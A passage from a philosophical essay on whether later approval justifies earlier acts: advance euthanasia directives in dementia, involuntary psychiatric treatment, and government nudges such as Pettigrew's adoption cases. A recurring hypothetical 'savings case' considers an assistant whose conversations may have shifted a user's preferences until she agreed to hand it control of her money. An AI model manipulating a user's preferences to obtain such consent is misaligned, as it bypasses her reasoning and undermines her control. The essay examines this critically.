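In November 2020, the review committees revised their guidance to match the ruling, as the Dutch newspaper NRC reported in *Wilsverklaring krijgt meer gewicht bij euthanasie* (2020). Under the Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie's *Inlegvel EuthanasieCode 2018*, a patient who objects while she can still express her will may thereby withdraw her request, in which case euthanasia can't go ahead. If she objects after losing that ability, she can't withdraw the request, but her objection counts as evidence about her physical and mental condition, including whether she is really suffering. Doctors don't have to ask such a patient whether she currently wants to live or die.

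Professional bodies have since gone back to giving more weight to the patient's current wishes. The ethicist Govert den Hartogh (2024), in *Het behandelverbod uitgehold* (roughly, "the refusal of treatment hollowed out"), describes guidance from December 2023 in which a working group on long-term care concluded that a written directive can never fully replace a client's current wishes. The working group applied this even to advance refusals of treatment, which had caused little controversy before. Under the Dutch Civil Code an advance refusal is in principle binding, whereas no doctor has to grant a request for euthanasia. Den Hartogh argues that the new guidance contradicts both the Code and the Supreme Court's principle that a person who has become incompetent can't undo what she did while competent.

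Cases like the woman's remain rare. Den Hartogh counts two a year from 2018 to 2020, six in each of the next two years and nine in 2023. The Hungarian article *Hollandiában tavaly több mint 10 ezren haltak meg eutanázia által* (444.hu, 2026) cites the review committees' figures for 2025: 499 cases of euthanasia for people with dementia, with 11 examined in which the patient could no longer decide. Nearly everyone with dementia who receives euthanasia in the Netherlands therefore asks for it while still competent.

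Belgium may give the patient's later self more say. The Brussels Times' *Belgian Christian Democrats ignite debate on euthenasia in advanced dementia cases* (October 2026) reports that the justice ministry has drafted a law that would let people with dementia request euthanasia in advance. Doctors would not go ahead if the patient later showed signs of refusing.

### Later refusals and later permissions

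The Belgian draft treats a later refusal as decisive even when the patient couldn't make a valid request. One argument for this is that consent allows other people to act but doesn't require them to. A doctor who doesn't act on a patient's permission leaves her as she was, while a doctor who overrides her refusal does something to her that she is trying to prevent. This would explain why a refusal has to meet fewer conditions than an agreement. The argument is stronger for euthanasia, which is irreversible and leaves no later self who could approve of it.

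The cases differ in what happens when others follow the earlier self.

| Case | Earlier self | Later self | If others follow the earlier self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | Refuses the offer | Accepts it | She keeps a task she no longer wants |
| Dutch patient | Requests euthanasia | At times seems to refuse | A doctor ends her life while she may be resisting |
| Patient who asks for water | Refuses food and fluids in advance | Asks for a drink | Carers leave him thirsty |
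| The Russian | Forbids his wife to revoke the document | Asks her to revoke it | He loses the land |

Some people direct that nobody should give them food or fluids if a stroke leaves them unable to decide. The committee behind the Royal Dutch Medical Association's January 2024 guidance on stopping eating and drinking thought that carers should still respond if such a patient asks for water. Den Hartogh disagrees, and compares giving the patient water to force-feeding a hunger striker who has become delirious. When a committee member asked how anyone could refuse a patient who wants a meatball, den Hartogh replied that one can refuse if the meatball is poisoned, as the person who wrote the directive believes it is.

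But a man who asks for a poisoned meatball presumably doesn't know about the poison. The thirsty patient may be right about everything that matters to him, since he is thirsty and water would help. His earlier self disagreed about whether staying alive in this state was worth it. Den Hartogh has a strong legal argument, because the Code protects the earlier refusal, but calling the water force-feeding suggests that the patient is resisting when he is reaching for the glass.

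This case is also a problem for the asymmetry between refusal and permission. When carers ignore the person's permission by withholding the drink, he suffers from thirst, although ignoring a permission was supposed to leave him as he was. So the asymmetry works best when ignoring a permission does the person little harm. A later refusal can't always be final either. Carers sometimes have to treat an incapable patient who resists, and the Dutch rules on compulsory treatment that the regional disciplinary board cited require them to try to get her permission first.

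It also matters who chooses the default. The Russian's document gives the land away automatically, so his wife keeps her promise by doing nothing. If the transfer had needed her signature, she would have had to give away his inheritance over his objections, and the same promise would look much harsher. By choosing the default, the young man also determined whether his later wishes would count as requests or refusals.

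In the savings case, if the assistant ignores the user's later permission, she spends an evening or two a month on paperwork. The assistant has no duty to manage her money, so it could decline without imposing anything on her. But the asymmetry doesn't make her acceptance invalid. If a first refusal always outweighed a later agreement, nobody who had turned down an operation could ever agree to it. The asymmetry supports at most caution, such as asking her again in a month.

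### What loss of capacity explains

The Dutch patient's directive had no power over her while she was competent, since a competent patient's latest preference determines what doctors may do to her. Under Dworkin's precedent autonomy, too, an earlier decision governs only when the person can no longer make the kind of decision he thinks deserves respect. The earlier self's authority in medicine therefore depends almost entirely on the later self's loss of capacity. The user in the savings case reasons as well as she ever did, so these medical arguments give her earlier refusal no power over her later agreement. If anything, they support the agreement, because it is the most recent decision of a competent person.

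Only the Russian's case supports the earlier self against a later one of sound mind. He predicted the change, said that he would regard it as a kind of death, and obtained a promise against it from someone he trusted, while the user just said no. If she had also told the assistant in the first month never to accept her agreement if she changed her mind, it would have had a reason to hesitate. But most people would still let her cancel that instruction in the eighth month.

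The Russian also lost his ideals without any help from his wife. Suppose she had wanted to keep the estate, and had spent ten years inviting landowners to dinner and mocking his pamphlets until he gave in. If he then asked her to revoke the document, she could hardly claim that he had released her, even if he was sane and connected to his younger self by every memory and trait except his socialism. Her conduct over those ten years would undermine the claim whichever view of personal identity is correct.

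## Treatment refused at first and approved afterwards

Suppose a teacher has not slept for six days and believes that her neighbours are recording her through the walls. She refuses to go into hospital, but two doctors admit her anyway and give her medication. Three months later she is back at work and says the doctors were right. Most people side with her later self, which makes this a good case for the post-change standard. But the doctors who overrode her refusal also caused the change that led her to approve.

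### From parents to psychiatrists

The idea that later approval can justify an imposed act was first applied to children. In *Paternalism* (1972), Gerald Dworkin (not Ronald Dworkin, who wrote about Margo) argued that parents may, and sometimes must, restrict a child's freedom because children are bad at putting off pleasures and at judging what they will need later. But he thought this power had a moral limit, because parents are betting that the child will eventually see that the restrictions were wise. He called this later recognition "future-oriented consent".

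He doesn't extend the bet to adults. He distrusts theories on which forcing an adult only carries out what that adult would want if fully rational, because they disguise the interference with the adult's liberty. He asks instead what fully rational people would agree to in advance, as insurance against their own lapses. He thinks they might accept a compulsory waiting period before suicide, but not an absolute ban.

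Gerald Dworkin does consider later opinions in one of his examples. A driver who thinks fastening a seat belt is too much trouble might admit, after a bad crash, that the trouble was small. Dworkin points out that this involves predicting both what will happen and how the driver will then evaluate it. People are more reluctant to accept interference when the disagreement is about values. The teacher's doctors made both predictions, since they expected her to get worse without treatment and to be glad afterwards that she had been treated.

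The American psychiatrist Alan Stone applied similar reasoning to psychiatric commitment in 1975. He defended treating some patients against their will, partly because he expected them to be grateful once they were better, and his view became known as the "thank-you" theory.

The philosopher Rosemary Carter developed the idea into a general theory that covers adults. *Justifying Paternalism* (Carter, 1977) defines a paternalistic act as coercive interference mainly for the person's own welfare. Such an act seems to violate the person's right to be left alone, but people can give up a right by consenting. Van De Veer (1979), in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, quotes Carter's conditions for consent. The person may consent explicitly before or after the act. It is also enough if, after the act, she is disposed to consent when asked or given a relevant piece of information. So the teacher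 could count as consenting even if nobody ever asked her.

### An intervention that justifies itself

Carter saw that this theory needs an exception. In her master's thesis, *A justification of paternalism* (1974), she argues that consent is sufficient unless someone obtained it by "warping" the person's preferences or it results from missing information or a logical error. Phipps-Morgan, in *Autonomy and Paternalism* (2012), reports that Carter's 1977 article similarly requires that the interference itself not cause the later consent, so the interferer may not brainwash the person, distort her desires or beliefs, or withhold relevant information.

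The two parts of that summary differ. If the interference may play no part in causing the consent, the teacher's approval doesn't count, because she approves only now that the medication has worked. Almost no successful psychiatric treatment could then pass. If Carter excludes only warping, the teacher's approval may count, but warping needs a definition. The wording of the thesis suggests this narrower rule, which makes Carter's theory a post-change standard that includes part of a process standard.

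Without some such exception, the theory is circular:

1. An imposed act is justified if the person later approves of it.
2. Some acts cause the person to approve of them.
3. An act that is certain to cause approval is certain to meet the condition in step 1.
4. Such an act is therefore justified, whatever else it does to the person.

A hospital might have a drug whose only effect is to make patients agree with whatever the staff have done. Step 4 would then justify the hospital in locking up anyone it liked. If the drug failed on a third of patients, step 4 would make their admissions unjustified, even though the hospital had interfered less with their minds.

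One could retreat to a weaker claim, that approval is only evidence that an admission was good for the patient. The same problem returns. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ordinary hospital's admissions benefit half its patients, and that 80 per cent of those who benefit approve later, against 30 per cent of those who don't. Learning that a patient approves then raises the chance that she benefited from 50 per cent to about 73 per cent:

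(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.4 / 0.55 ≈ 0.73

Everyone in the hospital with the drug approves, so 0.8 and 0.3 both become 1, and the result is 0.5 / 1 = 0.5. An outsider who hears a patient's thanks there learns nothing about whether the admission helped her.

### Restoring judgement or replacing it

The teacher's doctors can reply that after they gave her medication, she slept, her fear passed, and she thought about what had happened and made up her own mind. They can say the treatment caused her approval only by enabling her to judge, as glasses enable someone to read a sign.

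Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, makes much the same distinction. He argues that brainwashing invalidates consent because it bypasses a person's reasoning, and that it would equally invalidate consent given beforehand. So brainwashing gives no special reason to reject consent given afterwards. He doesn't say exactly which causes are acceptable, because he regards that as a question for anyone with a theory of consent. Gerald Dworkin's view of paternalism also fits the doctors' reply, since he thought people would most readily accept interference that preserves or improves their ability to make and carry out their own decisions.

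The reply relies on a third self, the teacher as she was before she fell ill. Saying that treatment restored her judgement means that she now reasons roughly as she did then. If she had dreaded hospitals all her life and had no objection to them after treatment, the treatment would have changed more than her illness. The comparison is harder for someone who has been ill since the age of fifteen and has no adult judgement from before the illness. Chwang notices a similar gap with children whose parents indoctrinate them, because they never held an earlier opinion that could count against the later one.

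Her approval can't itself prove that her judgement is back. If doctors treat a patient's thanks as a sign of recovery and her complaints as a symptom, no patient can show that the doctors were wrong. They need to test her judgement on other matters, such as whether she can explain what the medication does and what its side effects are, or weigh up whether to move house. The doctors' reply gains support if patients who do well on such questions mostly approve and those who do badly mostly don't, but loses support if approval comes mainly from patients who can't say why they take their tablets.

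What the teacher cared about before her illness also matters, and friends, letters and past decisions can show some of it. According to Phipps-Morgan, Carter suggested predicting consent by asking whether an act fits the person's permanent aims and preferences. The same comparison could help check consent after someone has given it. An interviewer from outside the hospital should ask the patient whether she approves of the treatment, preferably after she has gone home, because a patient who wants to be discharged has a reason to say that her doctors were right. Taking her off the medication to see whether she still approves would be a poor test, because the illness might return, and a change of mind then wouldn't show that the drug had produced her approval.

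Another method is to ask patients about someone else. Linstow and Urfer-Parnas (2025), in *Involuntay hospitalization for purpose of treatment*, interviewed nine patients with schizophrenia at discharge from a Copenhagen hospital. They asked the patients whether their admissions could be justified, and how they would react to a person in the condition described in their own charts. A patient who would send that person to hospital but thinks her own admission was unjustified may be objecting to how the staff treated her, or may not recognise herself in the chart. Nine interviews are too few to show how common either reason is.

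### What involuntary patients say later

In larger studies, researchers have asked patients directly whether their admission was right. In an English study published in 2009, the psychiatrist Stefan Priebe and his colleagues followed 1,570 people admitted to hospital against their will. They interviewed half of them within a week of admission, and 51 per cent of that half again a year later. Of those interviewed at one year, 40 per cent considered the original admission justified. The researchers counted only ratings above the neutral midpoint as positive, so the other 60 per cent include people who had no view either way.

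Only about a quarter of the 1,570 therefore gave an opinion at the end. The approval rate among patients who had a first interview would have been about 20 per cent if all those lost afterwards had disapproved, and about 69 per cent if they had all approved. Neither extreme is likely, but patients who are angry about their admission may well be the ones who don't want to discuss it with a researcher.

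Priebe also ran a study with Onchev, Raboch and colleagues in 11 European countries with considerably different commitment laws. They interviewed 2,326 involuntary patients within a week of admission, 1,809 of them after a month and 1,613 after three months, and asked whether the admission had been right. By three months they had lost 31 per cent of the patients, a smaller share than in the English study but still a large one.

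*Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* covers ten European countries, and its sample may overlap with that of the 11-country study. At three months the researchers interviewed 1,353 patients, two-thirds of the total. Of these, 847 (62.6 per cent) approved of their admission and 506 (37.4 per cent) disapproved. The approval rate among all patients could be anywhere from about 42 per cent, if everyone the researchers missed disapproved, to about 75 per cent, if they all approved. About one in nine of those interviewed was still in hospital and so depended on the staff whose decision they were judging.

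The studies followed different patients in different countries, so the higher figure at three months doesn't show that approval fades by the end of a year. Both sets of results weaken the case for relying on future consent. If a doctor had admitted the patients in the ten-country study because she expected them to approve later, she would have been wrong about more than a third of those interviewed. She could try to predict which patients will approve. In the English study, patients were more likely to approve if they lived alone, functioned worse at the start, or were more satisfied with their treatment in the first week. But she can't learn how satisfied they are with treatment until after she has admitted them.

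The ten-country results are also some evidence, though not strong evidence, against the simplest form of the circularity worry, that forcing medication on people makes them approve of it. Of the patients who had been forcibly medicated, 57.7 per cent approved, compared with 64.6 per cent of the others, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors. Seclusion and physical restraint made no significant difference. However, staff probably forced medication on the patients who objected most, and many of the others presumably took similar drugs without being forced. The comparison is therefore better evidence about the effect of force than about how the drugs affect patients' opinions.

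Women, and patients with schizophrenia or another psychotic disorder, were more likely to disapprove. Many of the psychotic patients may not have recovered their judgement, or they may have recovered it and still objected. The percentages fit both explanations, so a separate test of judgement is important.

### Needing treatment and consenting to it

Suppose the teacher says, "I was very ill and I needed to be in hospital." She has agreed with the doctors about her condition, but she hasn't yet said whether they were entitled to force her.

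Many patients make that distinction themselves. Katsakou and her colleagues interviewed some whose views were mixed. These patients believed that they had needed urgent treatment and that hospital had prevented further harm, but they thought a shorter voluntary stay, or less coercive help at home, might have been enough. Those who thought their admission had been wrong described it as an unjust violation of their autonomy and a permanent threat to their independence. The mixed group's complaint matches a rule Gerald Dworkin proposed for paternalistic laws, which requires society to use any alternative that achieves the same end without restricting liberty, even at great expense. Under that rule, a patient who needed treatment can still have a fair complaint about compulsion.

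People with long-standing eating disorders gave similar answers in *Severe and Enduring Eating Disorders* (2026). More than half had been through formal compulsory treatment. Many accepted in retrospect that inpatient or involuntary care had been necessary, especially to get them eating again, but they viewed it negatively overall and associated it with a loss of control. *Impact of Psychiatric Hospitalization on Trust, Disclosure and Working Alliance* briefly reviews earlier research and describes the findings on patients' attitudes as mixed and often conflicting. It cites interviews by Sibitz and colleagues, in which some former patients described involuntary care as a necessary emergency brake, some as an overreaction, and others as a practice that needed improvement. The last group could not fully express their view by answering yes or no to whether the admission was right.

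Chwang goes further and separates consent even from gratitude. On his account, consenting to an act, before or after it, means not minding it, in the sense of giving up any claim to compensation or to press charges. If a prankster throws Chwang's bag into a river, and a poisonous scorpion had just crawled into it, Chwang can be glad that the bag is gone and still demand that the prankster pay for it. He can also consent to something he never wanted. A graduate student once cited an unpublished draft of his and asked permission only afterwards. Chwang hadn't wanted to be cited, but he didn't mind and told the student so.

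His account sorts out several things that the teacher might say.

| What the teacher says | Was treatment needed? | Is she glad of it? | Does she consent afterwards, in Chwang's sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I needed help, but they should have let me go in voluntarily, and I'm making a complaint." | Yes | No | No |
| "They saved my life, and I'm still suing over how they held me down." | Yes | Yes | No |
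| "I'd have recovered at home, but I don't hold it against them." | No | No | Yes |
| "They were right, and I have no complaint." | Yes | Perhaps | Yes |

Survey respondents judged whether the admission was right or justified, so the percentages probably combine the second and fourth answers and may leave out people who give the third. They therefore don't show how many patients consented afterwards.

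### Approval after the act and permission before it

Even the fourth answer comes too late to have guided the doctors. Van De Veer objected that a person keeps a right until she gives it up, so it is a mystery how consent in June could have removed a right she held in March. He also pointed out that a patient might die in an accident before she could approve, so whether it was right to treat her would depend on luck.

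Chwang replies that we can judge acts either by how things turn out or by what it was reasonable to expect. A future event can be an ordinary reason to act now, as when a bank lends money because the borrower will repay it next year. If we judge by reasonable expectation, an accident makes no difference, because the doctors had good grounds to expect approval when they acted. He thinks luck can affect consent given beforehand in the same way, since a surgeon may operate in good faith on forged evidence that her patient has agreed.

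The comparison with a loan is of limited help, because the bank risks its own money on a borrower who has signed an agreement, whereas the doctors risk the teacher's freedom on an agreement she is refusing to make. And if the doctors' expectation that she will consent justifies their decision, her later consent does not, as Chwang accepts. Suppose the doctors admit two patients on identical evidence, and one later thanks them while the other sues. The doctors had the same authority over both on the day of admission, so that authority must have come from something already true then, such as the patients' impaired judgement and the danger they were in, rather than from what either patient said later.

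The chapter *Weak Paternalism*, on the Victorian Web, argues that someone who stops a stranger from crossing an unsafe bridge acts rightly if the stranger's decision is seriously impaired and nobody yet knows that he would object. If he then condemns the rescue, it would be wrong to stop him a second time, but the first rescue was still justified. His later approval or disapproval thus affects what others may do next. It is also evidence about whether the rescuer's policy is good, unless the rescue itself instilled that attitude.

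Chwang's hardest case is a man who has sex with people despite their refusal, because he expects them not to mind afterwards. This is rape whatever they say later. Chwang suggests at one point that the man may have acted permissibly if the other person really doesn't mind, which few people will accept. His better answer is that sex is special, because a refusal at the time outweighs consent given at any other time. This rule also explains why someone who agreed yesterday can refuse today. But if the rule applies to sex because of what sex involves for a person's body, it is hard to see why it shouldn't also apply to staff who hold a patient down and inject her. They may have a good justification if she can't judge her own situation, but it isn't her consent.

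In the savings case, the user accepts the assistant's offer before it moves any money, but she approves the change in her preferences only afterwards. Because she doesn't mind the change, she has given subsequent consent to it in Chwang's sense, unless the conversations produced that consent by bypassing her reasoning. The assistant can't claim, as the teacher's doctors do, that it restored lost judgement, because the user hadn't lost hers.

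## A government nudge towards adopting a child

A nudge is a way of presenting options that steers people without forbidding any option or making it much harder to get, whereas admitting a patient to hospital against her will takes a choice away from her. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the term in their book *Nudge* (2008). A canteen that lists apples at the top of its menu nudges customers towards apples, if people tend to pick what they see first. Pettigrew warns that many findings of this kind have failed to replicate, but he assumes for the sake of argument that this one is sound. He then asks whether a government could use this tendency to steer someone into adopting a child.

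### Better off by whose judgement?

Thaler and Sunstein say that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". In Pettigrew's account of their test, the government may nudge someone if an idealised version of that person would assent after the nudge, given plenty of time to reflect, all the relevant information and none of the person's usual biases or trouble with numbers.

Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, admits that the phrase leaves open whether to consult people before or after the nudge. The timing usually makes no difference. One of his invented characters, Edna, is a professor who keeps meaning to join her university's pension plan. She is very glad when the university starts enrolling staff automatically, and she would have welcomed the change if asked a year earlier. Another, Ted, is a smoker who wishes he had never started. He quits because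 he can't bear the pictures on the packets, and he would have approved of them beforehand too. Sunstein compares nudges like these to a satnav, which finds the route better than the driver could but lets the driver choose the destination.

The timing does matter for Jonathan, who liked talking on his phone while driving until vivid warnings put him off. Now he can't imagine why anyone would do it. Mary is a harder case because she had no preference to begin with. A default rule puts her in a cheap health plan with limited cover, and she prefers it. If the rule had put her in an expensive plan with better cover, she would have preferred that one.

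Mary will approve of either plan, so the planner can't use her approval to choose between them. Sunstein concludes that the planner must investigate her welfare directly, or find out what informed people choose when they have to decide for themselves. He concedes that it may not be entirely comforting if a nudge passes the test because it changed people's preferences, and he recalls the last lines of Orwell's *1984*, where the hero has learned to love Big Brother. He still thinks the test is useful because it excludes some nudges. For example, a redesigned canteen would fail the test if it led an employee to choose salad and she disliked it.

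The economist Robert Sugden has objected that the test works only for the few people who admit to problems of self-control, and that in other cases it is openly paternalistic. Sunstein answers the first point with a small online survey in which 70 per cent of about 200 people said they had such problems. He answers the second by saying that he and Thaler are mild paternalists, and that the test is meant to constrain what paternalists do. But if that is its purpose, the cases of Jonathan and Mary are a serious problem for it, because a planner who can change people's preferences can also change what the test permits.

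Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, objects to the idealised judge. Thaler and Sunstein judge whether a choice is correct by the person's own "purified" preferences, but behavioural economists have found that people don't have a stable ranking of the alternatives. If Mary has no ranking until the default rule gives her one, removing her biases won't uncover one.

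### Happy Parent

Suppose a man is fairly keen to stay child-free. He values his friends and his free evenings, but he knows that if he adopted, he would come to value bringing up that particular child far more. The government sends people of his age a leaflet listing ways to spend their forties, with adoption at the top. He adopts, his values change as predicted, and he is delighted. This is a version of a case Pettigrew calls Happy Parent. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) says that he himself has struggled for over a decade to decide whether to adopt.

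If the government asks the new father whether he assents to the nudge, he will say yes. Idealising him doesn't change his answer. More information might correct a false belief about what childcare costs, but he doesn't love his child because of a false belief. The nudge therefore passes the test by changing the values he uses to judge it, much as the drug in the imaginary hospital made patients agree with whatever the staff had done. Pettigrew thinks a government that did this would exceed its remit. Defenders of nudging say it helps people pursue the ends they already have, but this nudge gave the man a new one.

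Harsher methods could also win his later approval. The government might have subjected him to subliminal messages or emotional blackmail for months. As long as he now treasures the child enough, he may be happy that it did.

Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, accept that the test is indeterminate for life-changing decisions, because people might be happy with either choice. If the government had left the man alone, he would have kept his old values and been content without children. Both a nudge towards adoption and a nudge away from it would therefore have passed the test. Paul and Sunstein think that directly comparing welfare might settle the matter, although they see serious questions about whether such different lives can be compared.

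Indeterminacy alone might be harmless. A canteen that has to list apples or pears first can toss a coin if its customers will be content with either. Pettigrew makes a stronger complaint, that the test gives the wrong answer about this nudge even if we ignore the alternative.

### Being glad afterwards

The reasoning behind the test is familiar from ordinary life. Elizabeth Harman was deciding one evening whether to work on a paper or go to the cinema, and she chose to work because she realised she would be glad the next day that she had. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Harman (2009) asks why this seems sensible when the same reasoning can lead to terrible decisions. A girl of fourteen can correctly predict that if she conceives now, she will love her child and be glad that she did, but she should still wait.

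By "glad" Harman means preferring what happened to the alternative, whatever mood the person is in. She suggests that the girl's reasoning relies on a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, if you reasonably expect that you will later reasonably prefer something, and you won't then be in a worse position to know or judge, you should prefer it now. A similar principle for beliefs is attractive. If I know that tomorrow, with better evidence, I will believe it rained in Paris today, I may as well believe it already. Beliefs are always meant to be true, and whether it rained in Paris today won't change overnight.

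Our reasonable preferences can change because who we love changes. Once the girl has a child, she can reasonably be glad that he exists, even if she grants that her life would have gone better had she waited. But before she conceives, there is no child for her to love, so love for him can't yet justify that preference. Harman therefore rejects Reflection for Desires. She still accepts that expecting to be glad of an action is usually some evidence that it is a good idea. It was evidence in the case of her paper, because she would be glad precisely because working was better. Several things can defeat that evidence, including that the gladness would come from love for a particular person.

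The new father's gladness comes from that source. On Harman's account, his approval is little evidence of whether adopting was the best choice for him, though his attitude is perfectly reasonable. This also affects what a government could learn by surveying adoptive parents. In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, Harman (2015) argues that a woman can decide rationally about motherhood by relying on what others tell her. Harman also considers the objection that parents' reports are unreliable because they reflect the parents' gladness that their children exist. A government could reduce this problem by asking parents about sleep, money and friendships instead of whether they regret having their children.

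Pettigrew gives a case similar to the fourteen-year-old's. Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, the virus and the risk will be gone, but she will have a different child. Whichever child she has, she will come to prefer having had that one. Deborah reasons that conceiving now is permissible because, if she does, she will be glad she did.

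Pettigrew thinks the woman overlooks her present values. Her later selves would be equally attached to whichever child they had, so their preferences cancel out, and she now strongly prefers the child without the risk. He concludes, like Harman, that she should wait, but he also rejects the reasoning about the paper. Being glad about one choice doesn't show how good the other would have been for the person choosing. Harman could answer that she claimed only that gladness is usually a sign of the better choice. That claim is enough to support an ordinary decision about how to spend an evening, but it doesn't help a government justify a nudge that itself creates the parent's love for the child.

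A government also has to justify what it does to somebody else. *Transforming Others* (Howard 2015) describes an old French circus clown whose father broke his legs in childhood so that he would walk comically, and who grew up to bless his father for it. Howard argues that the father considers only the future in which he breaks the legs. Had he left them alone, his son would presumably have grown up horrified at the idea. Howard allows predicted attitudes to count, but only if we include those from every relevant future. For the man and the leaflet, this gives approval in both futures, so we are back to Paul and Sunstein's indeterminacy. Howard also concentrates on parents to set aside the question of whether they have the authority to decide, but a government that nudges an adult still has to answer that question.

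### Asking before and after

An obvious repair is to allow the nudge only if the man would assent both before and after it, with full information and time to think on each occasion. This two-sided standard blocks the nudge in Happy Parent, since he wanted to stay child-free, and it also blocks the subliminal messages. The government couldn't actually ask him in advance, because some nudges work only on people who don't notice them. Pettigrew doesn't regard this as a problem, because Thaler and Sunstein's test was already about what an idealised person would say.

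He then describes a case in which both answers are yes and the nudge still seems wrong. A second man values being a parent a great deal and being child-free only slightly less. If he stays child-free, his values won't change. He will always slightly wish he had become a parent, but he will still enjoy his life very much. If he adopts, he will come to value parenthood much less than he does now. The value he places on being child-free will fall even further, so he will still rank parenthood first.

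In this case, called Unhappy Parent, the man prefers parenthood to the child-free life both before and after the nudge, and he would be grateful for the nudge at both times. Yet it leads him into a life he will hardly value once he is living it, when he could have had one he valued highly throughout. He would pass both interviews because the interviewer asks only which life he ranks higher, not how good either life is to the man living it.

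This case is based on one by the philosopher Krister Bykvist, and Pettigrew credits him with a version of it. Bykvist's *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006) examines what is prudent for someone whose choices will shape his preferences. In one example, a man considering marriage knows that he will prefer to be single if he marries and married if he stays single. Both options fail if we judge them by whether he would later prefer to have chosen differently. But if he would be only slightly restless as a husband and thoroughly miserable as a bachelor, he should marry. Bykvist concludes that how you would have felt about a life you never lead is irrelevant to what you prudentially ought to do.

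In the savings case, the only harm the two-sided standard did was to leave things as they were. In Unhappy Parent, the two selves agree completely, but following their agreement makes the man's life worse by his own standards.

### The weighted average

Pettigrew's own theory is the aggregate standard. His book compares a person to a university, which lasts for a century while its members come and go. The present self is like the university's chief executive, who decides on behalf of all the other members, past and future.

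To evaluate a life, Pettigrew takes the value that each self places on it while belonging to that life. He calls these values local utilities. He multiplies each one by the weight of the self it belongs to, and the total is the global utility of the life. With one present and one future self, the rule is:

global utility of a life = w × (its value to him now) + (1 − w) × (its value to him once he is living it)

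Here w is the weight of the present self. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The best choice is the one with the highest global utility, and a nudge passes if it steers the man towards that choice.

Suppose each man gives his present self a weight of 3/4 and his future self a weight of 1/4, and values the two lives as follows.

| Case | Life | Value to him now | Value once he is living it | Global utility |
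|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy Parent | Parent | 8 | 128 | 38 |
| Happy Parent | Child-free | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Unhappy Parent | Parent | 128 | 12 | 99 |
| Unhappy Parent | Child-free | 120 | 120 | 120 |

In Happy Parent, adoption scores 3/4 × 8 + 1/4 × 128 = 6 + 32 = 38, which is more than 12, so the nudge passes. In Unhappy Parent, it scores 3/4 × 128 + 1/4 × 12 = 96 + 3 = 99, which is less than 120, so the nudge fails. The two-sided standard gave the opposite answer in both cases.

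Usually nobody can be sure how a man's values will change. Suppose that in Happy Parent there is only an even chance that he will come to love parenthood, and that otherwise he will go on valuing it at 8. The global utility of adopting is then 38 in one outcome and 8 in the other, so its expected value is 0.5 × 38 + 0.5 × 8 = 23, and the nudge still passes. Pettigrew takes these probabilities from the present self alone and doesn't average them with what earlier or later selves believe. All the selves want true beliefs, and a present self who has weighed the evidence properly has already done what it can to form them. But a future self who wants different things could complain if the present self considered only its own wants.

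The calculation leaves out what the father thinks of the child-free life that he didn't lead. Pettigrew defends this omission with a case about taste. One pill makes you love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more. Another makes you hate lemon sorbet and hate chocolate ice cream slightly less. A cafeteria offers you the first pill followed by lemon sorbet, or the second followed by chocolate ice cream. You should obviously take the first menu because you will love what you eat, even though you will wish you had ice cream. If you take the second, you will get the dessert you prefer but hate it. The unhappy father is like someone who chose the second menu.

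### Where the weights come from

Pettigrew thinks some choices of weights are more reasonable than others, though he doesn't think rationality fixes the weights. An earlier self's sacrifices can earn it a say over a living will, and they matter here too. In the savings case, the self who refused the assistant's offer can claim some weight because selves like her went without things to build up the savings. Pettigrew also allows a person to give less weight to selves who share fewer of his memories and beliefs, which are usually the selves further away in time.

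A self also deserves more weight if its values resemble those of the present self, at least on matters relevant to the decision. If two selves disagree only about whether a dead novelist should be prime minister, their disagreement is irrelevant to a decision about pensions. Pettigrew includes this rule because otherwise a person could abandon his values whenever other values would be easier to satisfy, and we tend to accuse people who do that of selling out.

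*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021) says that the present self must give future selves some weight because its decisions affect them, though it may favour itself a little. The man in Happy Parent therefore can't set his future self's weight to zero, which would turn the aggregate standard into the pre-change standard.

### What intense preferences can buy

Pettigrew began by saying that a government which nudged the happy father would exceed its remit, yet with these numbers his own theory permits the nudge. Adoption wins if 8w + 128(1 − w) is more than 12, where w is the earlier self's weight. That holds unless w is at least 116/120, or about 97 per cent.

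Pettigrew's Aneri, a police recruit who adopts the values of the job, faces a choice with the same structure. Suppose that she values police work at 2 before joining but would come to value it at 18, and that she would value the alternative, working as a conservation officer, at 6 either way. She should join if her future self has more than (6 − 2) / (18 − 2) = 1/4 of the weight. The more she would come to value police work, the smaller this fraction becomes.

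This is a serious problem when another party controls how strong the later preference is. If a government or a company can make someone love the result ten times as much, the average will favour that result under nearly any weights. Suppose the father would come to value parenthood at 1,208 instead of 128. His future self would then need only 1/300 of the weight for the average to favour parenthood. In the savings case, equal weights produced a tie at 5. If the assistant had also raised the value she places on handing over control from 5 to 20, her agreement would stand unless her earlier self had at least 16/17, or about 94 per cent, of the weight. The aggregate standard gives an influencer a reason to create intense preferences, whereas the simple post-change standard only required a preference strong enough to change the ranking.

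Harman had already argued against letting the more intense gladness decide. She imagines a mother of four who is barely making ends meet. A fifth child would make her and the other four considerably worse off, so she knows she shouldn't have one. If she does, she will love that child and find the thought of its not existing unbearable. If she doesn't, she will be mildly glad, as people are of a prudent decision. Comparing how glad she would be in each case favours having the fifth child, but only because love makes people gladder than prudence does.

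The same thing can happen to Deborah. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she now values having the child with the risk at 1 and having the other child at 9, and that she would value having either at 10 once it was born. With a weight of 3/4 on her current values and 1/4 on her later ones, waiting has the higher average. But perhaps a child with a tragic prognosis would make her fiercely protective, so that she would value having it at 50. Conceiving now would then average 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 50 = 13.25, while waiting would average 3/4 × 9 + 1/4 × 10 = 9.25. Pettigrew gets the right answer about Deborah only by assuming that she would bond equally strongly with either child.

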